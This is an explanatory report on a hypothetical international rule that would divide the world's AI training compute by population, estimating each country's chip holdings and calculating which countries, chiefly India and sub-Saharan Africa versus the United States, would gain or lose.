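# Winners and losers if AI training compute were divided by population

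## What dividing training compute by population means

Dividing AI training compute by population is a hypothetical rule for international AI policy. Governments would agree on a limit for the computing power used worldwide to train AI models in a given period, and each country could use a share of that total equal to its share of the world's population. No government has adopted such a rule. Adopting it would change a lot, because the United States holds most of the world's AI chips and has about 4% of its population.

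### Training, inference and the chips that do both

"Compute" means computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. During training, computers work through a huge body of examples and adjust the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the number of these operations used to build a model or improve it afterwards.

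Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent spends a day working on a piece of software. The same chip can train a model one week and serve customers the next, so the distinction depends on how the chip is used. Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and developers use the graded results to adjust it. Generating those attempts is inference, but it counts as training compute because its purpose is to improve the model.

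In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, floated the idea of regulating the split directly. Companies might have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and limit research and development to 20%. This limit would grow with a company's fleet, so a company that doubled its chips would be allowed to double its training.

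An AI chip is a processor for doing this arithmetic in bulk. Sastry and colleagues reserve the term for high-end data center hardware, which leaves out phones, laptops and gaming cards. That exclusion may not last. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, governments might have to put consumer chips under a trading scheme too, or make manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI.

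Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is a quantity of chips with the processing power of one H100. The H100 is a data center chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container, and 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI to put the world total of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, rounded here to 20 million H100-equivalents for simpler arithmetic.

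H100-equivalents measure the amount of hardware, and FLOP measure the computation it does. One H100 running all year at 40% of its peak speed, a reasonable assumption for training, performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Negotiators could therefore write a cap either as operations per year or as the number of H100-equivalents that may train all year, and convert between them.

### Why compute is easier to count than data or ideas

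People can email copies of a dataset or an algorithm across a border, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of chips that matter to a regulator. First, large-scale training is hard to overlook because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Second, a supplier can refuse to hand over chips, and a data center can lock a customer out. Third, computing power is easy to measure and report. Fourth, very few companies make the hardware.

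According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An inspector with access to a handful of sites could therefore count most new AI chips as they leave the factory.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the company that owns them, which is good for open research but leaves out more than a fifth. Even with a complete count, two countries with equal compute might not have equally capable AI, because compute is only one of several inputs and better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

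Sastry and colleagues give redistribution of AI development "across and within countries" as an example of what control over compute would make possible. They say they disagree widely about which of their examples would be desirable.

### A limit on each run leaves nothing to divide

Most proposals to restrict AI through compute would limit the size of a single training run or the speed of a single cluster (a group of chips that work as one system), not the world's total compute. They aim to help governments prevent dangerous models by restricting the large runs that produce the most capable ones.

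Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from eight proposals for international agreements. Four set no numerical threshold because they deal with verification methods. The other four set the limits below.

| What the limit applies to | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP (four proposals) | 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP (three proposals) |
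| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP (one proposal) | Any change that raises capability (one proposal) |
| Speed of one cluster | 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second (two proposals) | 16 H100s, 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (three proposals) |
| Training compute of the whole world | None | None |

The thresholds for banning a run outright differ by a factor of a thousand, which reflects how little agreement there is on where danger begins. The bottom row is the one that matters for division. If every government enforced a ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, training all year at 40% of peak speed, could still perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, enough for some 25,000 runs at the limit. With the ban at 10²⁷, the figure is about 250 runs. Such a rule limits the size of each run but not the total, so one country's training doesn't reduce how much another can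 do.

Under a global cap, by contrast, the total is fixed, so any computing operation one country uses is unavailable to the others, and somebody has to decide how much each country gets. Two of the eight proposals go partway toward such a cap by calling for limits on chip production. Those limits would slow the growth of the world's stock of chips, but they alone would not determine which countries may use the chips for training.

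### Plan A and its permits

Cap-and-trade is the usual way to manage a fixed total. An authority sets the total, issues permits that add up to it, and lets the holders buy and sell them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), one of the proposals to apply the idea to AI, calls for market-based incentives for efficiency, arguing that the race for scale has priced out academics and smaller companies and increased environmental harm.

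The nearest proposal to a cap on national totals is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a long scenario presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the groundwork. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side may audit.

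With the chips under supervision, the governments can limit how fast the supply grows. Under the terms quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the participating countries let their production of robots and compute grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States is capped at 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs on the order of $200,000. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend.

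This cap is generous. One country's allowance of five billion H100-equivalents is 250 times the world's present stock. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the aim is to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. Plan A also sets worldwide limits on some kinds of inference. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, lists a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what users ask, and 100 billion for services without that protection.

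The proposal lacks a rule for deriving national numbers from the global one. The LessWrong reviewer expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no Schelling point between China and the United States, meaning an outcome so obvious that both would settle on it without much argument. The reviewer thinks the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has, while a per-capita limit would cut China's lead. That must refer to China's lead in robots, because the United States is far ahead in compute, and a per-capita limit there would put China in front by about four to one.

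Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that by 2040, at the end of the scenario, the United States has 35% of compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%, compared with 80%, 8% and 12% before the deal. This split is much more equal but still far from equal shares per person. The United States would have about eight times its population share of 4.2%. China, with 17% of the world's people, would have slightly more than its share, and the remaining 79% of humanity would have 45% of the compute. The split looks like the result of bargaining and building rather than a formula.

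The plan is also loose about how governments would make decisions. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes between them, and quotes its description of decisions by a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought this was the best way. That may be a fair choice for a scenario, but it means that a country with little clout has no claim to any particular amount of compute. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as observers with less than a real vote, who follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

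Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes a dividend of $1 million per American adult by 2035, and $10,000 for each of some 4 billion adults elsewhere, excluding China because it would have its own AI boom. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that once AI can do every essential task, compute and robots become the bottleneck on growth, and the share of income that goes to such capital rises toward 100%. If that is right, it may matter a great deal who holds the permits. The paper surveys state-issued compute and robot permits as one means of redistribution, along with basic incomes and various taxes.

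### The division rule

Equal per-capita division supplies the missing step with a single formula:

eᵢ = C × pᵢ / P

Here C is the global cap, pᵢ is the population of country i, eᵢ is that country's entitlement (the part of the cap it may use), and P is the world population. A country's share of the compute equals its share of the world's people. The rule comes from proposals to cap the world's carbon dioxide emissions and give every person an equal share of the right to emit. Governments have argued over that principle in climate negotiations for decades without adopting it.

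Dividing a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents among the world's 8.3 billion people gives one H100-equivalent for about every 415 people. A country of 83 million, roughly the size of Germany, has 1% of the world's population and would be due 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw around 200 megawatts. If negotiators halved the cap, the country would be due 100,000, but its share would still be 1%, because the level of the cap doesn't affect how it is divided.

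The formula does not include wealth, engineering talent or existing data centers. It equalizes compute per person between countries, but the entitlement belongs to the country rather than its residents, so a government could give all of it to one company.

The formula is simple, but applying it requires six judgments. The first is how much compute each country has now, which depends on whether a chip in Malaysia owned by an American company counts as Malaysian or American. Each country's entitlement can be calculated from a cap and population figures, and subtracting its current compute from that entitlement shows whether it wins or loses. Some working hardware in the losing countries would sit idle unless its owners could use it for inference. The winning countries would have the right to train but lack the chips to do it. If governments may sell entitlements they cannot use, one must estimate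 the price and the resulting payments. The effect on power is harder to judge, since a country that sells its entitlement gains income but no AI industry. The last judgment is whether the governments that stand to lose would sign, and whether their voters would let them.

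## Measuring how much AI compute each country holds

A country's "national holdings" can mean the chips located there, the chips its companies own, the compute its developers use, or the training compute behind the models made there. These measures give different results. If an American company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese customer, for example, all three countries could count it as their own. For most countries, the available figures are also rough.

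### Why location is the measure to use

An entitlement is a limit that a government has to enforce, so it makes sense to count the chips located in its country, which it can find and switch off. A government has the legal power to send inspectors to data centers on its territory. Countries also report their greenhouse gas emissions by territory.

The drawback of counting compute by location is that a country may host an industry without directing it. For 47 countries and territories, Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, recorded which elements of the AI supply chain local companies supply and which take place on local soil. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. A count by location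 would charge every American-owned chip in Malaysia against Malaysia's entitlement, even if Malaysian developers could not afford to rent those chips.

Counting by ownership would fix that problem but create a conflict over authority. The US and Malaysia could both claim to regulate a Microsoft data center in Malaysia, because the US government can give orders to Microsoft and the Malaysian government controls the land and the power supply.

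The users of AI compute change too quickly for national totals to be based on use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI. Both companies are American, so the deal did not change any national total. If the tenant had been foreign, a count based on use would have shifted 1.5% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents to another country when the contract was signed, although the chips stayed in Memphis.

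The training compute of finished models is the closest of the four measures to what a cap would limit, but it can be estimated only after training, and only if developers disclose enough. Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. A tally of released models also leaves out experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. For these reasons, negotiators could not use it to measure a country's holdings.

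### Three ways to locate the chips

The best current estimate comes from customs records. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% was in all other countries combined.

According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, the method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, the step that joins a processor to its memory. This lets analysts trace most chips from one place. The report also says that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. These figures deserve some caution because the report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington.

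China could plausibly hold 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are weak. In the sales data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips count as about 35,000 H100-equivalents. About 139,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed to comply with US export rules, count as only 21,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty that counted chips instead of processing power would nearly double China's measured share.

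Customs records can also be wrong because traders can lie. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An estimate based on Malaysia's figure would count $3.2 billion of hardware in the wrong country. In the largest case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $3.2 billion of servers would hold about 180,000, a little under 1% of the world's stock. An error of that size would hardly affect China's total but could greatly distort Malaysia's.

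A second approach is to list individual clusters from public sources. Using this approach, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. The dataset is detailed, but in March 2025 it covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as a lower bound, because the dataset includes only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

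The cluster count gives China a higher share than the customs records do, even though it is a lower bound for China. This can happen because the share also depends on how many American chips the count misses, and it misses most of the world's chips. The two sources also cover different dates. If 78% of new compute went to the United States in early 2026, China's share of the total has probably fallen since the cluster count.

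The third approach, the only one not from Epoch AI, measures electricity. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers from more than 27,000 pieces of public evidence. Because few operators say whether a site runs AI, they trained a statistical model on the 181 observations with direct evidence of AI hardware or purpose-built facilities. They then used it to identify similar sites from features such as power capacity, rack density and liquid cooling, and counted doubtful sites only in part.

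One study found 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, of which 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%, was in the United States. These sites consumed 57.2 terawatt-hours of electricity, including 45.5 in the United States, China and South Korea combined. Other countries used about 20%.

A power count is likely to give the United States a smaller share than a compute count. Newer chips do more work per watt, and export controls keep the newest ones out of China, so an American gigawatt probably supports more computing than a Chinese one. The inventory also includes mixed-use sites, where some of the electricity runs ordinary cloud services, and it describes 2024, before the largest American additions. Even so, the three estimates of the American share lie between two-thirds and three-quarters, which is close agreement for such different methods.

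### Owners and users

Ownership of the chips is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon but do not include every owner.

The 71% is close to the 72% from customs records partly by coincidence. The ownership figure includes chips that the five companies keep in other countries, and it leaves out all other American owners. xAI's two Memphis data centers alone had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and including them would raise the American share to about 74%. If each country's compute were measured by ownership rather than location, the United States would therefore lose somewhat more in the division, and countries that host American data centers would lose less.

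| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute delivered, from customs records | 2022–2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of known clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Electricity used by AI data centers | 2024 | 66% | 13% with South Korea | 20% |
| Compute owned by five US companies | End of 2025 | 71% | not comparable | not comparable |

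Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. The compute used by Google's and Meta's AI laboratories is harder to measure because the parent companies also use the same chips for advertising and cloud customers.

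All five of these developers are American, and together they probably used less than half of the world's operational compute. The rest went to smaller developers, to companies running openly available models, and to uses such as the systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed. Nobody has published a breakdown of that share by nationality, so a count by use would cover the best-known companies but have no figures for most countries.

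### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 totalled 20 million H100-equivalents. It published this estimate in May 2026, so the figure is sometimes given that date. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes the underlying dataset, which tracks shipments and total capacity across the major chip designers. The estimates are based on financial reports and company disclosures, and each has a range. For example, estimated sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the first quarter of 2024 were 550,000, with a range of 467,000 to 647,000.

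A chip may sit in a warehouse after it is sold. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

Two smaller totals fit the same series. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported "over 15 million" in January, and Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives 17.1 million. Sales had reached about 16 million by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December, so the three figures were most likely taken at different times, with some revision in between.

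A larger estimate of the world total is harder to accept. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that more than 60 very large data centers, operating or under construction, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives a world total of about 44 million, more than double the total for the previous December.

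Sales appear too low to account for a stock of 44 million H100-equivalents. About 4 million were sold in the last quarter of 2025, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. At that pace, sales in the first half of 2026 added about 11 million and brought the total to only 31 million, including some chips that were not yet running. The discrepancy disappears if only about 8 million of the 12 million were in operation, since 8 million is roughly 27% of 31 million. Liang's figure almost certainly compares unfinished sites with finished ones.

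Extending the same calculation to the end of September 2026 gives about 39 million sold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* allows a rough check. It puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold over a year, which would turn the 16 million of September 2025 into 42 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's own processors alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in that quarter. The newest total is therefore around 40 million, though this is an extrapolation, whereas the 20 million figure is an estimate from sales data.

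Press reports are often out of date. *Weekly* (2026), a newsletter about the chip industry, quotes a July 2026 New York Times article as saying that data centers contained "about 20 million A.I. chips". It is unclear whether that number is a count of physical chips or the December total in H100-equivalents.

The choice of total does not affect the shares. If the total stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, the customs estimate gives the United States 14.4 million, China 2 million and the rest of the world 3.6 million. If it is 40 million, each figure doubles.

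### China's total

China's holdings are uncertain mainly because some of its chips arrive illegally. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, quotes an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. This agrees with Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips and may be the same estimate.

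The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and press investigations, then scaled this up by assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light. It combined the result with a second estimate based on the number of dealers in China and the volumes they handle.

The 300,000 H100-equivalents in alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself, so that legal and domestic compute must be about 1.2 million. Adding the low, middle and high estimates of smuggling brings China's total to about 1.5, 1.9 or 2.8 million, which is 7%, 9% or 14% of the world stock of 20 million. The customs figure of 10% is within this range, and the 15% from the cluster count is just above it. Smuggling does not change the world total, which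 is based on sales, so a smuggled chip added to China's count should be subtracted from another country's.

Estimates of China's domestic chip production are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, which may differ from actual performance. In the notes to its sales data, Epoch AI cautions against taking the ranges for Huawei too literally. But the possible error is limited, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia supplies somewhat over 60% of the world's total, so Huawei's output is about 2.5% of new compute. If the true figure were twice as high, China's share of new compute would rise by two or three percentage points.

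China's total depends partly on what counts as "in China". Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, a commentary that cites Reuters, mentions about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stored in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100, so this stockpile would equal almost a third of the middle estimate for China at the end of 2025. However, the chips add no usable training compute while they are in storage. Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries, which US rules generally allow. The totals above exclude this rented compute, so China's total would be higher if compute were counted by who uses it.

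### India, Africa and other places with little data

For most of the world, the only firm number is the 18% of AI compute held outside the United States and China. That figure is a very loose upper bound on the share of any other single region.

The power inventory allows tighter bounds for some countries. Xie and colleagues project that the three largest hosts of AI data centers in 2030 will be the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom, in third place, would have 1.4 gigawatts and use 8.1 terawatt-hours a year, so countries outside the top three should each use no more than about that amount. India's consumption is projected to grow 9.7-fold between 2024 and 2030, which implies that it used at most about 0.8 terawatt-hours in 2024 (8.1 divided by 9.7), or 1.5% of the world total of 57.2. The same calculation puts Malaysia, with projected growth of 8.1-fold, below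 2%.

The figure given for Japan is a 3.8-fold growth in emissions, not electricity use. If Japan's emissions per unit of electricity do not rise, its electricity use must grow at least that fast, so its share in 2024 was below 4%. The United Kingdom's share can be estimated rather than only bounded, since a 28-fold expansion to 8.1 terawatt-hours implies about 0.3 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 0.5% of the world total.

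| Country or region | Share of world AI compute | At 20 million H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | at most about 1.5% | 300,000 | Electricity, 2024 |
| Malaysia | below 2% | 350,000 | Electricity, 2024 |
| Japan | below 4% | 750,000 | Electricity, 2024 |
| European Union | below 18% | 3.6 million | Remainder after the US and China |
| Gulf states | below 18% | 3.6 million | Remainder after the US and China |
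| Sub-Saharan Africa | below 18%, probably far below 1% | 3.6 million | Remainder after the US and China |

These bounds treat a share of electricity as a share of compute, and they apply 2024 shares to a stock of compute that has grown a great deal since. They are too rough to rank India against Malaysia, but they do show that India's share of the world's compute is a small fraction of its 17.8% share of the world's people.

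Sub-Saharan Africa's share is the hardest to measure because no published count reports it separately. Xie and colleagues expect the ten largest national markets to have 93% of capacity in 2030. Unless a sub-Saharan country makes the top ten, which seems very unlikely, the region would then share the remaining 7% with well over a hundred other countries. Its true share is probably so small that an error in estimating it would hardly affect the region's calculated gain, since the region would be entitled to 16% of the cap either way.

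The European Union's upper bound of 18% is also loose. Epoch AI says Germany and France play marginal roles, which suggests a share well below that, but the remark is based on the dataset that covers only 10–20% of the world's compute.

Announced plans are a poor measure of how much compute a country holds. Epoch AI lists a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that might contain 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. Saudi Arabia's planned sites include one of 5 million, and the Indian conglomerate Reliance plans one of 1.1 million in Gujarat for 2027, nearly four times the table's upper bound for all of India. The estimates for such sites are very rough, and most are calculated from a stated power capacity. The projection by Xie and colleagues, in which no country outside the top three has more than 1.4 gigawatts in 2030, evidently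 includes only part of the Abu Dhabi campus. A division today would have to ignore all of these plans, but if it happened in 2030, the Gulf states might be among the losers.

### How much of the compute trains models

All of these figures cover hardware that could train a model, but no source counts how much of it is used for training in each country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) groups research, training and inference together, and the power inventory does not separate them either.

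OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20–30% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The labs inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%. The total of 35–45% is a rough ceiling on the share these developers used for training, because it covers everything they do, including answering requests from hundreds of millions of users.

If we assume that frontier developers spend half of their compute on training and research, frontier development would take about 20% of the world's compute, or 4 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. Smaller developers and companies that build recommendation systems also train models. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but this doesn't show how much is used for training, because cloud customers may be training or running models.

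The boundary between research and training is also unclear. Before a final training run, developers do many experiments to decide how to build the model. A cap on final runs alone would not limit these experiments, but enforcing a cap on everything that improves a model would require access to records that companies keep secret.

An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, so it suits training better than inference, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Li found that in one year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore serve very different numbers of users.

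The lack of data separating training from other uses of chips matters most for the United States when calculating an entitlement to train. If every country used the same fraction of its chips for training, national shares of training would equal national shares of hardware. But the five developers with the most compute are all American, and the largest sites that Epoch AI can link to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in Texas, Indiana and Tennessee. The American share of training is therefore probably higher than the country's 72% share of hardware, though nobody has measured the difference.

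## Calculating entitlements and ranking winners and losers

People are much easier to count than chips. The standard source is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, whose figures UN agencies use for about a quarter of the indicators that track the Sustainable Development Goals. Worldometer, which bases its country list on UN data, gives 2026 populations of 1.477 billion for India, 1.413 billion for China and 349 million for the United States, out of a world total of about 8.3 billion.

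Other population counts differ slightly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 342.6 million Americans and a world population of 8.2 billion. The six-million difference in the U.S. count is large for one country, but the American share is 4.2% either way. The bureau also warns that some of its national data are several years old. At one H100-equivalent for every 415 people, a government that added ten million names to its census would gain about 24,000 H100-equivalents, so negotiators would probably prefer UN estimates to national ones.

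They would also have to decide who counts as part of which country. Worldometer lists Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao separately from China. Including their 31 million people would add about 75,000 H100-equivalents, or 2%, to China's entitlement. Sub-Saharan Africa has 15.7% of the world's people without Sudan and 16.4% with it, both rounded here to 16%.

Entitlements also depend on which year's population figures are used. If national growth rates stay the same for ten years and world population grows as the Census Bureau projects, China's share would fall from 17% to 15.5%, a loss of 300,000 H100-equivalents under a cap of 20 million. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's entitlement would rise from about 280,000 to 360,000. A treaty could avoid these changes by fixing the shares in a base year, but then fast-growing countries would get less and less compute per person.

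### From population to gap

Environmental researchers have done this kind of calculation before. In *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water*, Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister (2021) worked out Switzerland's share of several global environmental limits and compared it with the country's actual impact. They tried five ways of sharing, including equal division per person, and stressed that choosing among them is a value judgment.

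The compute calculation starts with a cap equal to the illustrative world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. This cap allows all existing hardware to be used for training year-round, so any change in a country's position comes from the division alone. India has 1,477 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 17.8%, which entitles it to 3.56 million H100-equivalents. It holds at most about 300,000, so its gap (entitlement minus holdings) is at least +3.26 million. The United States, with 4.2% of the world's people, is entitled to 0.84 million. It holds 14.4 million, so its gap is −13.56 million, a loss of 94%.

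The concentration ratio compares the two shares directly:

rᵢ = (hᵢ / H) ÷ (pᵢ / P)

Here hᵢ is the country's holdings, H is the world stock, and pᵢ / P is the country's population share. A ratio of 1 means a country's share of compute equals its share of population. The American ratio is 72 divided by 4.2, or about 17.

| Country or region | Population share | Holdings share | Entitlement (thousands of H100-equivalents) | Gap (thousands) | Concentration ratio |
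|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 72% | 840 | −13,560 | 17 |
| European Union | 5.4% | 5–9% | 1,080 | −720 to +80 | 0.9–1.7 |
| Japan | 1.5% | 0–4% | 295 | −455 to +295 | 0–2.5 |
| Singapore | 0.07% | 0–2% | 14 | −386 to +14 | 0–28 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.14% | 0–2% | 28 | −372 to +28 | 0–14 |
| Malaysia | 0.44% | 0–2% | 88 | −262 to +88 | 0–4 |
| United Kingdom | 0.84% | about 0.5% | 169 | +69 | 0.6 |
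| Ethiopia | 1.7% | 0–1% | 335 | +135 to +335 | 0–0.6 |
| Brazil | 2.6% | 0–1% | 515 | +315 to +515 | 0–0.4 |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 0–1% | 584 | +384 to +584 | 0–0.3 |
| Pakistan | 3.1% | 0–1% | 625 | +425 to +625 | 0–0.3 |
| Indonesia | 3.5% | 0–1% | 694 | +494 to +694 | 0–0.3 |
| China | 17% | 10% | 3,400 | +1,400 | 0.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 16% | 0–1% | 3,200 | +3,000 to +3,200 | below 0.1 |
| India | 17.8% | 0–1.5% | 3,560 | +3,260 to +3,560 | below 0.1 |

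Nigeria and Ethiopia are also part of the sub-Saharan total. The ranges for Japan, Malaysia and India and the rough British estimate come from electricity data. No comparable figures exist for Singapore, the Emirates, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ethiopia or Brazil, so their upper limits are assumptions and probably generous. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, gives all countries outside the United States, China and the European Union a combined 5%. If that is even roughly right, only a few of these countries could be at the top of their range.

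Even so, the ranges are narrow enough to tell whether most countries would win or lose. Indonesia would need 3.5% of the world's AI compute to break even, more than twice the upper estimate of India's share. The available data are not enough to tell whether Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates would win or lose.

Because the cap equals the stock, the gaps of all countries add up to zero. The United States gives up 13.56 million H100-equivalents of training rights. China receives 1.4 million of them, and the other 12.16 million go to the remaining 79% of humanity, though a few countries in that group also lose rights.

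### Ranked by amount

India would gain the most of any country, and sub-Saharan Africa as a region would gain almost as much. China would come next, well behind both, because it has nearly as many people as India but already holds 2 million H100-equivalents, more than half of its entitlement. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would each gain several hundred thousand.

The United States loses 13.56 million, while no other country or bloc in the table loses as much as 1 million, even at the top of its range. If the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the Emirates and Malaysia were all at the top of their ranges, their combined loss would be about 2.2 million, or a sixth of the American loss.

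### Ranked by proportion

A country's proportional change is its gap divided by its holdings. When the cap equals the stock, this is 1/r − 1, where r is the concentration ratio. A higher ratio therefore means a larger fraction lost, so the table's last column also gives the proportional ranking.

This ranking is not very informative among the winners. India's entitlement is at least 12 times its holdings, and sub-Saharan Africa's is at least 16 times. Ethiopia's entitlement would be 670 times its holdings if it had 500 H100-equivalents and 335 times if it had 1,000, although it would receive almost the same amount in either case. China and the United Kingdom both gain about 70%, but that is 1.4 million H100-equivalents for China and 69,000 for the United Kingdom.

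Proportions are more useful for the losers, because they show how much of a country's existing industry would exceed its allowance. The United States would lose 94%. If Singapore and the Emirates each held 2% of the world's compute, Singapore would lose 96% and the Emirates 93%. Malaysia's loss could not exceed about 75%.

Small host countries can lose most of their compute because data centers do not scale with population. A site the size of Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 300,000 H100-equivalents, would use about a twelfth of India's entitlement. The same site would be 21 times Singapore's entitlement of 14,200, so Singapore would lose 95% of its compute if it had no other AI chips. Iceland's entitlement is 970 H100-equivalents, which draw about one megawatt. If Iceland's only AI chips were in a site that size, it would lose 99.7% of its compute.

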